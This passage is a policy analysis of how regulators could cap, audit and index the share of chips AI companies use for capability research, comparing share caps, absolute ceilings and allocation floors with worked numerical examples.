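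Rollouts, the practice attempts in reinforcement learning, look like ordinary inference to anyone monitoring the chips, but their purpose is to change the model's parameters. Larsen and Dean's logs have a field for whether output feeds into training, so rollouts would be easy to count under a broad limit. A narrow limit on research agents might not count them, even when the practice task is a realistic piece of AI research that takes hours.

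Generating synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for use in training, also counts as capability research. AI Futures Project warns that a company could generate a large stock of it before a restriction began and train on it afterwards. A company could also report the compute used for customer conversations as external inference, then decide months later to train on those conversations.

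Larsen and Dean would count customer inference that the company trains on. AI Futures Project had earlier suggested a stricter rule, under which companies would agree not to train on customer data at all and not to buy AI-generated data from anyone else. Without the ban on purchases, an outside firm could run the rollouts or write the synthetic data and send back the results. A flat ban on training on customer data is easier to check, since a single customer conversation in a training set proves a violation. But it would also keep companies from training on records of real use, which can reveal where a model fails.

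Another problem is that when staff write training code with the company's public product, their requests go through the same servers as everyone else's. The log records the key or account behind each request, so the company can count its employees' use as internal, but use through personal accounts is harder to identify. Some customers also have contracts under which the developer keeps no transcripts, so an auditor can see how many tokens they used but not what for.

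Research done with a rival company's model may be the hardest part of this problem. When an engineer at one company uses another company's model for capability research, the second company correctly reports that it served a customer, and the first has no chip use of its own to report, so the research would appear in neither disclosure. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) raises this problem for rules about which models may do research, and it applies equally to a cap.

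The largest grey area is research that serves both safety and capability. A method that stops a model from inventing facts makes it both safer and more useful, and Larsen and Dean would count it. Their rule is hard to exploit, but it means that safety research counts toward a company's limit whenever it turns out to be useful. Under a tight cap, the company might drop safety work that improves its products and keep safety work that has no commercial value.

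AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture. If so, the exempt category may be small, and little would be lost by adopting a fallback that Westover and Sheffield mention. Under that fallback, narrow safety work and narrow product development would no longer be exempt if auditors found those lines too hard to draw.

### Publishing safety research instead of classifying it

AI Futures Project proposes a way to avoid much of this sorting. Government would set an allocation floor, a minimum share of the fleet that a company must use for safety research or give to outside safety groups. By default, the company would have to publish the code and results. Auditors would check that the work was public and would not need to decide whether it was really about safety.

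The scheme relies on companies' self-interest. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would pay for all the chips and then give its competitors the results by publishing them, so it would do better to use those chips to serve customers. Publication would also let outsiders spot obvious cases.

But requiring researchers to publish everything could make the research worse. The most relevant safety work often involves a company's current code and algorithms, which the company won't want to reveal, so researchers may end up studying older or simpler systems. AI Futures Project therefore proposes approving some exceptions in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and letting researchers appeal to the auditors for more. The auditors would see the complete records and have to make sure that the company published any capability progress. The floor would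 start at around 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm even if all of it effectively went to capabilities, and would rise once the arrangement seemed to be working.

Safety research can still advance capabilities as a side effect, even if companies have no motive to disguise capabilities work as safety work. A published training improvement speeds up AI progress for every developer, including foreign ones not bound by any cap. AI Futures Project assumed in its modelling that spending 25% of compute on published safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on them directly. The companies in that scenario spent only 5% directly, so the side effects doubled the total to the equivalent of 10%. Some motive for disguise may also remain, because a company with many more chips than its rivals can gain more than they do from a method everyone knows.

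AI Futures Project thinks private auditing is a competitive alternative to requiring publication. Auditors would confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability insights from it. Nobody would have to publish anything, but auditors would have to distinguish safety research from other research, which publication was supposed to make unnecessary.

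### Declared work and undeclared chips

Even if a company labelled every workload correctly, its report would cover only the chips in its database. Lifland therefore says the auditor has to confirm both that the visible compute is allocated as the company claims and that the company isn't using any compute the auditor can't see.

Suppose a company declares 1 million H100-equivalents and uses exactly 15% of them for capability research. If it also has 50,000 hidden ones and uses them all for the same purpose, the true share is 200,000 out of 1.05 million, or 19%. Stricter checks on the declared chips would make hiding chips more attractive.

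Lifland argues that nearly every method of slowing AI needs both checks, unless it is as extreme as shutting the chips down. Rules that require approval before training, a wait before a new model may do research, or continuous safety monitoring all fail if a company can break them on chips that nobody monitors.

An American developer's undeclared compute would more likely come from a cloud contract, a subsidiary or a business partner than from a secret data center. Those arrangements leave invoices, so an auditor could check the declared fleet against the company's payments and electricity bills. A government determined to hide chips has more options. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls.

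Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of verifying research restrictions, and expects automation to make the problem worse by removing the need for rare experts.

### What auditors have to work with

Scher, who also led the drafting of the MIRI treaty, lists 28 ways to verify or support bans on AI research, many of which could also help enforce a cap. The ones governments could use soonest depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews, ordinary intelligence gathering, and statements by several employees from different divisions that no forbidden work is under way. Scher thinks such statements would do little against a highly competent cheat. AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough for domestic rules if the penalties were harsh.

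Scher rates automated checks as the best way to monitor companies that have declared themselves. AI models would review research code and experiment logs, and classifiers would scan prompts and outputs for signs of restricted research. A person would review only the suspicious cases. Companies already scan their traffic for misuse, so scanning for AI research too would be a small step, but proving to an outsider that the scan covers everything would be much harder.

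Under a cap, capability research would be legal up to the limit, so these tools would have to measure how much of it was happening, not just detect it. But they could miss many small projects and still give a roughly accurate total, whereas a ban can fail because of a single missed project.

Checks on the chips themselves are further off. Scher expects them to need significant development first. In December, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, also judged in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools weren't ready to deploy.

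*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a November experiment in detecting undeclared training from the current flowing into a GPU. A sensor coil recorded 23.4 hours of this current as the GPU idled, trained models and ran inference. A statistical model learned the pattern of permitted work (idling and inference) and flagged anything that didn't match. It flagged at least 99.9% of the recording windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. When the GPU alternated between declared inference and hidden training, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

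The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate a fleet of a million chips would produce more than 110,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. They would also first need a recording that contains only permitted work. Kimpson found that if the operator trains a model during that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training and give no sign that anything is wrong.

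The more basic limitation for a cap on research is that Kimpson's monitor only distinguishes training from inference. A research agent and a customer's chatbot both run inference and presumably draw much the same current. Electrical measurements could help confirm that chips reported as idle are idle and that chips assigned to customers aren't training anything, but an auditor still needs the logs to learn who the inference was for.

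Auditing a limit would require people with access to the company's records. AI Futures Project describes a range of arrangements, from auditors who see only public information to auditors who have an employee's access to internal systems or work inside the company. As a precedent for auditors working inside the company, Scher notes that American nuclear regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Anthropic has begun to publish its own measurements, including one of how it allocates compute. It plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor these measurements, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

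An outside assessment of Anthropic shows how much the public may have to take on trust. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

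A compute audit should be easier than that assessment, because counting hours is simpler than working out what caused an acceleration. Percentages also reveal less than research results, so a company has less reason to redact them. Readers would still have to rely on how the auditor classified projects they can't see.

### How low a cap an audit could enforce

Larsen and Dean don't think the basic procedure is good enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies strong reasons to exploit the procedure's weaknesses. They worry that companies could use compute outside the company or label capability research as something else. Neither requires anyone to lie outright, since managers under pressure can drift towards convenient interpretations. Larsen and Dean estimate that additional auditing measures would keep error within about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure.

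The consequences of that estimate depend heavily on whether the 6% is a share of the whole fleet or of the reported figure.

| Company reports | True share could reach, if 6% of the fleet | True share could reach, if 6% of the reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 21% | 15.9% |
| 5% | 11% | 5.3% |

It seems safer to plan for the larger error. Hidden chips and mislabelled work can come from anywhere in the fleet, so lowering the cap doesn't reduce the room for cheating. Six per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 104,000 H100-equivalents, which could run between 20,000 and 2 million agents at the conversion rates used earlier.

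If the error is 6% of the fleet, an auditor could be sure that a company was within a 15% cap only if the company reported 9% or less. Under a 5% cap, no report would be low enough, because a company that reported zero might be using 6%. The lowest cap an auditor could confirm is therefore about 6%, and only for a company that claims to do no capability research. A regulator willing to let the true figure reach one and a half times the cap would have to set the cap at 12% or higher.

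A lower cap could slow AI down even if some companies cheated. A company that cheated and reached 11% under a 5% cap would do less capability research than an honest company at 15%, and far less than the developer with no limit in Larsen and Dean's example, at 66%. But a lower cap would put honest companies at a greater disadvantage. Under a 5% cap, a cheat could have 2.2 times as much research compute as an honest rival with a fleet of the same size, compared with 1.4 times under a 15% cap. A company that distrusts its rivals would therefore have more to lose by obeying the lower cap.

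With an error of that size, auditors could not reliably check a limit that covered only research inference. By the rough estimate given earlier, agents used no more than about 5% of OpenAI's compute in August 2026, so a 6% error could have hidden all of that use.

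## Absolute ceilings and shares of the fleet

A regulator can limit capability research with an absolute ceiling, a share cap or an allocation floor. An absolute ceiling is a fixed quantity, such as 100,000 H100-equivalents, and is the same for every company. A share cap is a percentage of each company's own fleet, so a company with more chips may do more research. An allocation floor sets a minimum percentage for some other use, such as serving customers, and research can use only what remains. A regulator could choose numbers that make all three equally strict for one company initially, but the limits would diverge as the company bought chips, and they would treat a larger or smaller rival differently from the start.

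### The proposals

In August 2026, AI Futures Project suggested minimums of 70% of a company's compute for external customers and 25% for transparent safety research. That leaves at most 5% for capability research, including experiments, agents and final training runs. The group offered these numbers as examples and wanted the government to adjust them as it learned to measure how fast capabilities were rising.

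In November, Larsen and Dean instead proposed directly capping the share of the fleet used for capability research, and modelled a 15% cap. The company may decide how to use the other 85%. Their website illustrates a milder version in which capability uses fall from 66% of the fleet to 20%. Customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, safeguard classifiers and other research each rise from 4% to 11%, and idle chips stay at 7%.

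The November cap of 15% is less than three times as generous as the 5% left by the August plan's floors, because the cap counts dual-purpose work towards the limit and the 5% does not. With the side effects of published safety research included, the August plan amounted to about 10%. Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, uses a 10% cap as an example.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay from June 2026, argues for an absolute ceiling. The essay proposes limiting the total compute each company may use for research in a year, taxing research compute below that limit while sparing small companies, and setting a separate limit on single training runs. It does not specify how high the ceiling should be.

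The limit on training runs is meant to keep a company from using its whole allowance on one model. A yearly allowance equal to 100,000 H100s running continuously, about 6 × 10²⁷ operations at their peak 8-bit rate, would let a company run 1.2 million of them for a month and then stop. A regulator who wants a steady pace would have to limit the number of chips in use at any one time, or measure use over weeks instead of a year.

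### Two developers

Suppose developer A has 2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and developer B has 200,000. Without a limit, both would put 66% of their chips into capability research, as in Larsen and Dean's example. The table shows how many H100-equivalents each could use for that research under a 15% share cap and under a ceiling of 100,000, before and after both fleets triple.

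| | A today | B today | A tripled | B tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 2,000,000 | 200,000 | 6,000,000 | 600,000 |
| No limit | 1,320,000 | 132,000 | 3,960,000 | 396,000 |
| 15% share cap | 300,000 | 30,000 | 900,000 | 90,000 |
| Ceiling of 100,000 | 100,000 (5%) | 100,000 (50%) | 100,000 (1.7%) | 100,000 (17%) |

The share cap cuts each developer's research compute by 77%. The ceiling cuts it by 92% for A, the leader, but only 24% for B, and a company with fewer than about 150,000 chips would be unaffected. After the fleets triple, the ceiling leaves B's research compute 75% lower than it would otherwise be.

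A cap set as a constant share of a growing fleet allows a growing amount of compute, as Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Once A's fleet has grown 4.4-fold, 15% of it equals the 1.32 million H100-equivalents that A used before the cap. If the fleet doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, A reaches that level in about 13 months. If it grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Li found for raw computing capacity, A needs about 19 months. At either rate, the 15% cap would stop holding A's research below its old level within two years, though A would still be doing much less research than it could without the cap.

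A developer's pace of progress doesn't rise in proportion to its chips, however. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that pace at a given level of capability rises with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling compute only doubles the pace. Gan did not estimate this relationship from data. If it is roughly right, the 15% cap would slow both developers to 48% of their unrestricted pace, while the ceiling would slow A to 28% and B to 87%. With ten times as many chips as B, A would progress about 3.2 times as fast as B under the share cap, but no faster than B under the ceiling.

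### Whether a smaller developer can catch up

Under a share cap, B can overtake A only by buying chips faster, using them better or copying A's ideas. Under the ceiling, B needs only to match A's skill to keep pace, and whatever it learns from A's published work helps it close the gap. The ceiling therefore appeals to anyone who worries, as IFP does, that one company will pull far ahead with models that nobody outside it can use.

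But having more companies at the frontier can also be dangerous. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* concedes that company-level ceilings would constrain only the leaders and let followers catch up, which makes some risks worse. Gan gives one reason: with more competitors, each company bears a smaller share of the risk it adds by speeding up, so each has more to gain from racing. A ceiling that everyone obeyed would remove much of their ability to race. The danger would come from cheating, or from the end of the ceiling, when several evenly matched companies would have strong reasons to speed up at once.

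A share cap, by contrast, could help the largest AI companies keep their lead. Critics quoted by NPR in September warned that a slowdown could entrench those companies just as others were trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). The risk is most obvious for a start-up with no product. Under a 15% cap, a start-up with 10,000 chips could use only 1,500 for capability research and would have to find another use for the other 8,500. OpenAI spent years on research before it had many customers, and a universal share cap would make that route nearly impossible.

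Exempting small companies would help, but any sharp cut-off would let companies just below it use more chips for research than companies just above it. Larsen and Dean include an appendix on how to limit their scheme to frontier developers. Suppose the exemption covers fleets below 100,000 chips. A company with 99,000 could use all of them for research, while B, with twice as many, could use only 30,000. B could do more research if it sold half its chips. Otherwise it would need a fleet of 660,000 before the cap allowed it as much research as its smaller rival.

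Both forms also affect competition for customers, because developers could use the chips taken from research to serve them. The 15% cap would free 1.02 million of A's chips and 102,000 of B's. The ceiling would free 1.22 million of A's and only 32,000 of B's. If most of these chips went to serving customers, A could cut its prices sharply, and B might catch up in research but lose the customers who pay for its chips.

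Companies that already sell a lot of inference, or whose research is weak, would therefore lose the least from a limit. Leicht (2026) notes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might move compute from research to inference, and adds that cynics might see Meta as better at deploying mediocre products than at producing breakthroughs.

Whichever form a regulator picks, it matters a great deal that it applies to every company. In Gan's model, when one lab alone cuts its research share to the level that all of them would choose together, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety benefit. The labs in the model are identical, so a common share and a common ceiling would initially be the same rule, and the model can't be used to decide which form suits companies as unequal as A and B. IFP wants pacing policies that don't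 systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. A common rule of either form meets that standard better than a voluntary pledge, although a ceiling would restrict the largest company most, however cautious it was.

### Buying, renting and splitting

To add one research chip under a 15% cap, a company has to add about 6.7 chips to its fleet in total. If it can earn back the cost of the other 5.7 by serving customers, the cap costs it little. The cap therefore gives a company that wants to do more research an extra reason to buy chips and find customers for them. Under the absolute ceiling, a company already at its limit would buy more chips only for other uses.

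Idle chips are a cheaper way to inflate a fleet. Larsen and Dean include them in the total from which they calculate percentages. If 7% of A's fleet is idle, those 140,000 chips let it use another 21,000 for research. A could also leave obsolete chips in its racks instead of scrapping them. The regulator could count only chips in use, which would reduce A's allowance from 300,000 to 279,000, but A might then give its old chips pointless work. The gain is limited in either case, since a hundred useless chips allow only fifteen more for research.

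Rented chips could count toward the owner's fleet, the tenant's, or both. If a cloud provider that also develops models and its tenant both count the same 100,000 chips, each gets an allowance of 15,000 from them. Counting chips only for the company whose work they run would prevent this, but a company could still inflate its fleet. B could lease 400,000 chips that already serve another firm's customers, then sell the service back to that firm. This would triple B's counted fleet and its research allowance without changing what the leased chips do.

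A merger between A and B would leave their combined allowance under the share cap unchanged at 330,000, though they might still gain by no longer duplicating experiments. A company would gain more by merging with one that does little research. If B merged with a firm whose million chips only served customers, its allowance would rise from 30,000 to 180,000. The share cap would therefore give research-heavy companies a new reason to sell themselves to cloud providers.

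Under the ceiling, companies would want to split up. A could triple its allowance by dividing into three companies, while merging with B would reduce their combined allowance by 100,000 research chips. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* says regulators would have to prevent such splits or count related companies' research together. Common ownership is fairly easy to trace, but it would be harder to decide how to treat ten independent start-ups that take A's money and sell it their results.

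Even if every company complies, the ceiling does not limit the industry's total. Fifteen developers using 100,000 chips each would do more capability research than A and B do today without limits. The 15% cap, by contrast, keeps the industry's total at or below 15% of its chips, however many companies share them. The essay raises the possibility of adding a limit for the whole field, since companies learn from one another's work.

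### Which number is easier to check

Leicht thinks limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but also fairly easy to game. An absolute ceiling looks simpler to audit than a share of the fleet because it has no denominator. The auditor doesn't need to know how many obsolete chips a company owns, and the company has no reason to exaggerate the size of its fleet.

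The auditor still has to establish that none of the chips outside the allowance are being used for research, and at a large company those chips are most of the fleet. On the cautious reading, Larsen and Dean's audit error is 6% of the whole fleet. That is 120,000 H100-equivalents for A, which is more than the entire ceiling, but only 12,000 for B. The ceiling is therefore easiest to check at smaller companies, which matter least. After the fleets triple, A's error is 360,000, so the auditor would have no realistic chance of telling whether A was obeying a ceiling of 100,000.

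The rough check suggested in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* has the same weakness. It subtracts a company's inference compute from its total compute and treats the rest as research. If A reports that 1.9 million of its chips serve customers, but 5% of those chips are actually doing research, the check would miss 95,000 research chips, and A's true research compute would be nearly double the check's estimate.

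Under a share cap, the research allowance and the auditor's error both grow with the fleet, so a 15% cap is no harder to check after the fleet triples. But a company can cheat either by hiding research or by overstating how much computing power it uses for other work. Overstatement is probably easier to catch, since an inspector can ask to see the chips.

A regulator could make a ceiling easier to enforce by confining capability research to named buildings. AI Futures Project suggests, for an international agreement, retrofitting data centres so that they can run only inference. The regulator could exempt a site with 100,000 chips and retrofit all other data centres. That would stop undeclared training at the retrofitted sites, but undeclared research agents could still run there because they need only inference.

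### When customers want fewer chips than the floor requires

The August floors would require A to use 1.4 million H100-equivalents for customers and 500,000 for safety research, leaving 100,000 for capability research. Suppose A's customers want only 1 million. If the customer floor is a percentage of the whole fleet, A can't comply. If it is a percentage of the chips in use, A can comply by switching chips off until the 1 million serving customers make up 70% of those still running. A would then run about 1.43 million chips, with 357,000 on safety research and 71,000 on capability research, and leave 571,000 idle.

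Unlike floors, a cap doesn't make a company's research depend on its sales. Under the 15% cap, A could keep 300,000 chips on capability research no matter how few customers it had. It could use the other 700,000 for safety work, rent them out or leave them idle.

A company short of customers would probably cut its prices before it switched off half a million chips. The public would get cheap AI, perhaps below cost, which supporters of floors might welcome. But the company could also pay a partner to send it worthless requests, so an auditor would have to check that customers actually wanted the output.

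Whether demand would fall short is uncertain. Gan cites Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company reports that demand for its compute has historically exceeded its capacity. In the same filing, the company warns that it may end up holding leased infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. A company that started with 19% of its fleet serving customers, as in Larsen and Dean's example, would have to multiply that share by 3.7 to reach 70%. Even with strong demand, it would need time to sign up customers and adapt chips bought for training.

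A floor for safety research has a different weakness, since on its own it may not reduce capability research at all. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares rules that include a safety floor for which all the extra compute comes from customers, leaving capability research unchanged. In Larsen and Dean's example fleet, a company could meet a 20% safety floor by cutting its customers' share from 19% to 3% and keeping capability uses at 66%. A company with paying customers is unlikely to cut their share that much, but it might make a smaller cut. The August proposal closes this gap by also setting a floor for customers.

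Gan's paper on allocation compares taking chips for safety from capability research with taking them from customers. The better choice depends on whether customers can use the chips that become free when capability research is finished. If they can, delaying research harms customers a lot, and taking the safety compute from them now does less harm. If they can't, delay does little harm and research should give up some chips. Research also becomes the better source once it uses more than about 64% of the fleet, even if customers could use every chip it frees. Gan finds from one leading developer's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of that spending presumably went to things other than capability research, so the comparison with the 64% threshold is loose, but it favours taking chips from research at the most research-heavy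 companies.

A floor of 100% for customers amounts to a pause. Every chip in use would have to serve customers and the company would leave the rest idle, with no training, experiments or research agents. AI Futures Project proposes this as a stopgap while the government prepares something better. Companies might still generate training data in advance, and their engineers would keep finding ways to make inference cheaper.

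An all-customer pause would also stop safety research that needs the company's chips. The group would like to add a safety minimum but admits that this would bring back the problem of distinguishing safety research from capability research. A 0% cap on capability research already has that problem, because safety projects remain legal and somebody has to classify them. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a regulator enforcing the all-customer pause would only have to observe that no compute is used to train or improve models.

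### Equal shares and equal ceilings between countries

The same arithmetic applies to an agreement between the United States and China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. If the two countries had 9 million and 1 million H100-equivalents, a 15% share cap would allow the United States 1.35 million for capability research and China 150,000. A ceiling of 150,000 for each country would leave China with the same amount but limit the United States to 1.7% of its compute. American negotiators would prefer equal percentages, which preserve their lead in research, and Chinese negotiators would prefer equal quantities, which erase it. The speed limits in the draft treaties set equal quantities.

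These preferences could change with each country's expectations. A government that expects its fleet to grow fastest should prefer a share, even if its fleet is smaller today. China might accept equal shares if it expected to make far more chips within a few years, and the United States might then find a ceiling more appealing.

American officials might also find a ceiling easier to accept than it sounds. Parrack argues that the United States could match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute and use the rest elsewhere. Under the equal ceiling, the United States would still have 8.85 million chips for its economy and armed forces, compared with China's 850,000.

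Those remaining chips give China a reason to distrust the ceiling. If the agreement collapsed and each country moved 66% of its fleet into capability research, American research compute would rise 40-fold, from 150,000 H100-equivalents to 5.9 million, while China's would rise only 4.4-fold. An equal ceiling therefore gives China equality only while the agreement lasts. To get lasting equality, China would have to ask for limits on the fleets themselves, which the United States would find much harder to accept.

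Another argument against equal ceilings, unrelated to wanting to win, is that they could make secret advances harder to deter. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan models a follower six months behind a leader that has stopped advancing. The follower catches up in 12 months with the compute Gan assumes it has, but in only 4.4 months with as much compute as the leader. Faster catch-up leaves the leader less time to respond to a secret advance, and Gan calculates that deterring one would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These numbers don't apply directly to an equal ceiling, which wouldn't halt the leader or make the two fleets equal, but they suggest that an agreement between closely matched countries needs better inspection than one that preserves a gap.

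### Combining the two forms

A regulator could combine a share cap with an absolute maximum, letting each company use 15% of its fleet or 300,000 H100-equivalents for automated research, whichever is less. Today A could use 300,000 and B 30,000, as under the plain share cap. After both fleets triple, A would still be limited to 300,000, now 5% of its fleet, while B could use 90,000. A's advantage in research compute would shrink from ten to one to about three to one, and B could use as much as A if its fleet reached 2 million.

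Adding a minimum allowance would protect start-ups without creating a cliff. With a minimum of 30,000, the rule becomes:

allowance = the smaller of 300,000 and (the larger of 30,000 and 15% of the fleet)

A company with 10,000 chips could use them all for research. B would be exactly at the point where the percentage starts to apply, and A would be at the maximum. The minimum would again reward splitting up, because A could gain 300,000 research chips by setting up ten small laboratories. The regulator would therefore have to count related companies together.

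Another option is to calculate each company's 15% from its fleet on a fixed date. A would keep an allowance of 300,000 and B one of 30,000, whatever they bought later. Companies would then have an incentive to pad their fleets only before that date. The rule would also fix the companies' relative positions, and a company founded later would have no allowance unless the regulator gave it one.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes letting a company earn a higher ceiling with an approved safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that it could manage faster progress. This would give A a reason to invest in safety once buying more chips no longer helped. The essay gives less support to an industry-wide total with tradable permits, like those governments use for carbon emissions. A computing operation is probably more dangerous in a leading company's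 research than in a start-up's, whereas a tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it is emitted.

As a compromise between countries, Parrack suggests that the United States could limit its research computing power to a multiple of China's, say twice as much. With China at 150,000 H100-equivalents, the American limit would be 300,000, much closer to the 150,000 it would get under an equal ceiling than to the 1.35 million under an equal share. By the square-root relationship, the United States would do research about 1.4 times as fast as China. Parrack says the United States could adopt this limit alone, but it would need a reliable estimate of China's research computing power, and an overestimate would raise its own limit.

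According to AI Futures Project, a cap set at any constant percentage causes most of its delay at relatively low levels of capability, when extra time is least valuable. An absolute maximum also helps with this problem, because it becomes stricter relative to the fleet as the company grows, so more of the delay should come later. But it leaves a larger overhang. If the rule ended after the fleets had tripled, A could increase its research compute 13-fold at once under the combined rule, compared with 4.4-fold under the plain share cap. A maximum that rose on a schedule would reduce that jump but allow more research in the meantime.

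## Adjusting a cap as inference becomes more efficient

A cap limits compute, but its supporters want to limit research, and developers keep getting more research out of each chip. A ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore loosen every year even if nobody changed the number. The labour that research agents can supply under a cap is

L = C × a × q

where C is the permitted compute, a is the number of tokens that each unit of compute produces, and q is the usefulness of a token. Faster inference software raises a, and so does a smaller model that does the same work. A model that fixes a bug in two attempts instead of six raises q.

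Suppose, for illustration, that a × q triples every year and a developer's fleet grows 2.5-fold a year. Under a constant share cap, labour would then grow 7.5-fold a year (3 × 2.5).

| Rule | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour under a fixed ceiling of 100,000 chips | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Ceiling that would hold labour constant | 100,000 | 33,333 | 11,111 |
| Labour under a constant 15% share cap | 1 | 7.5 | 56 |
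| Share cap that would hold labour constant | 15% | 2% | 0.3% |

Strict indexing would soon make a share cap impossible to enforce. In this example, the cap would have to be 2% after only one year. If the 6% audit error that Larsen and Dean expect applies to the whole fleet, an auditor could not confirm that a company was obeying a cap that low.

Holding labour constant is also stricter than it sounds, because the same allowance covers experiments. In Ryan Greenblatt's formula, the pace of software progress rises with labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If human staff are left out and a developer always splits its allowance between agents and experiments in the same proportion, cutting the ceiling to a third leaves labour unchanged but removes two-thirds of the chips for experiments, which slows progress by 39%. To hold the pace of progress constant instead, the regulator would cut the ceiling to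 about 55,000 chips after one year and 30,000 after two. The regulator therefore has to decide what to hold constant before it can choose how fast to lower the ceiling.

### How fast efficiency is rising

Li found that the number of agents each unit of compute could run rose almost 1.8-fold in a year, which is the nearest thing to a measurement of *a*. At that rate, holding token output constant would require lowering the ceiling from 100,000 chips to about 57,000 after one year and 32,000 after two. If the developer's fleet also grew 2.6-fold, as raw computing capacity did, a 15% share cap would have to fall to 3.3% in the first year.

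How much a regulator has to adjust a cap as hardware improves depends on the cap's unit. A cap in H100-equivalents already accounts for faster arithmetic but not for faster memory, which matters a great deal for inference. A regulator would have to adjust a cap on the number of chips, or on megawatts, for every kind of hardware improvement.

*The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that identical chips can deliver very different amounts of work depending on compilers, networking and the programs that serve the model. In training, developers typically achieve 20% to 60% of a chip's peak speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). If inference varies as widely, one company could get three times as much labour as another from the same declared compute.

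Scher and colleagues cite a threefold annual fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given level, which gives a rough check on Li's figure of 1.8. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data. If both shrink by the same factor, the number of parameters falls by a factor of about 1.7 each year (the square root of three), and so does the compute needed per token. This is close to Li's figure, but the agreement may be luck, since Li's figure could also reflect better chips and serving software.

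The usefulness of a token is much harder to measure. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with o1-high, which OpenAI probably built from it by training it to reason. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4o. But o1-high generates more tokens before it answers, so the usefulness of each token rose by less than the scores imply and may even have fallen. Access to a code interpreter or a web browser can also make each token more useful, without any training.

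If a grows 1.8-fold a year, q would have to grow 1.7-fold for the illustrative tripling to be right. That is plausible, but recent evidence suggests it could be too low. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If efficiency gains sped up by the same factor, a threefold annual gain would become ninefold, with a range from about 4 to 27. This is a rough guide, because METR's estimate covers all progress, including progress from additional chips.

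A cap would also slow the efficiency gains it has to be adjusted for. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model better algorithms as the result of spending on compute, and conclude that growth in the length of task AI agents can complete must be proportional to growth in compute. If so, a developer with less research compute would find fewer efficiency gains, and a regulator who extrapolated from the trend before the cap would tighten the cap too fast. However, the model excludes runaway progress from software alone, so it can't settle the matter for people who worry about that possibility.

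### Four ways to index

The simplest method is a fixed schedule, in which the law lists a ceiling for each year and nobody has to measure efficiency afterwards. Once the schedule is in force, a developer gains nothing by hiding an improvement, because revealing it would not change the ceilings. However, a developer does have a reason to look inefficient while forecasters are choosing the ceilings.

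A schedule for lowering the cap depends on an accurate forecast of efficiency gains. If it assumes a threefold gain each year and the true gain is ninefold, research labour triples annually despite the cuts. If the true gain is 1.5-fold, labour halves each year. Before METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the AI Futures Project team who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that automated researchers would outperform the best human team before 2029. After it, Lifland and colleagues all thought this would probably happen in 2027. A schedule legislators had based on the older forecasts would have been out of date before it took effect. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests a default schedule that officials can override, along with automatic circuit-breakers that tighten the limit when a measurement crosses a set level.

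Indexing the cap to the chip-hours needed for a standard task would track efficiency gains more closely. An auditor would keep a set of research problems, such as making a small model train faster, and record how many chip-hours each developer's agents need to solve them. If that number fell from 900 to 300, a × q would have tripled for that task, and the cap would fall by two-thirds. A developer at a 100,000-chip cap would keep 66,667 chips it should have given up if it hid the improvement, which it could do by running the test on old inference software or letting the agent think for longer than it needs to.

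The logs that Larsen and Dean propose would make such tricks harder, because an auditor could use them to calculate *a* from the company's everyday work, which the company can't slow down without hurting itself. The auditor would then need the test only to determine *q*.

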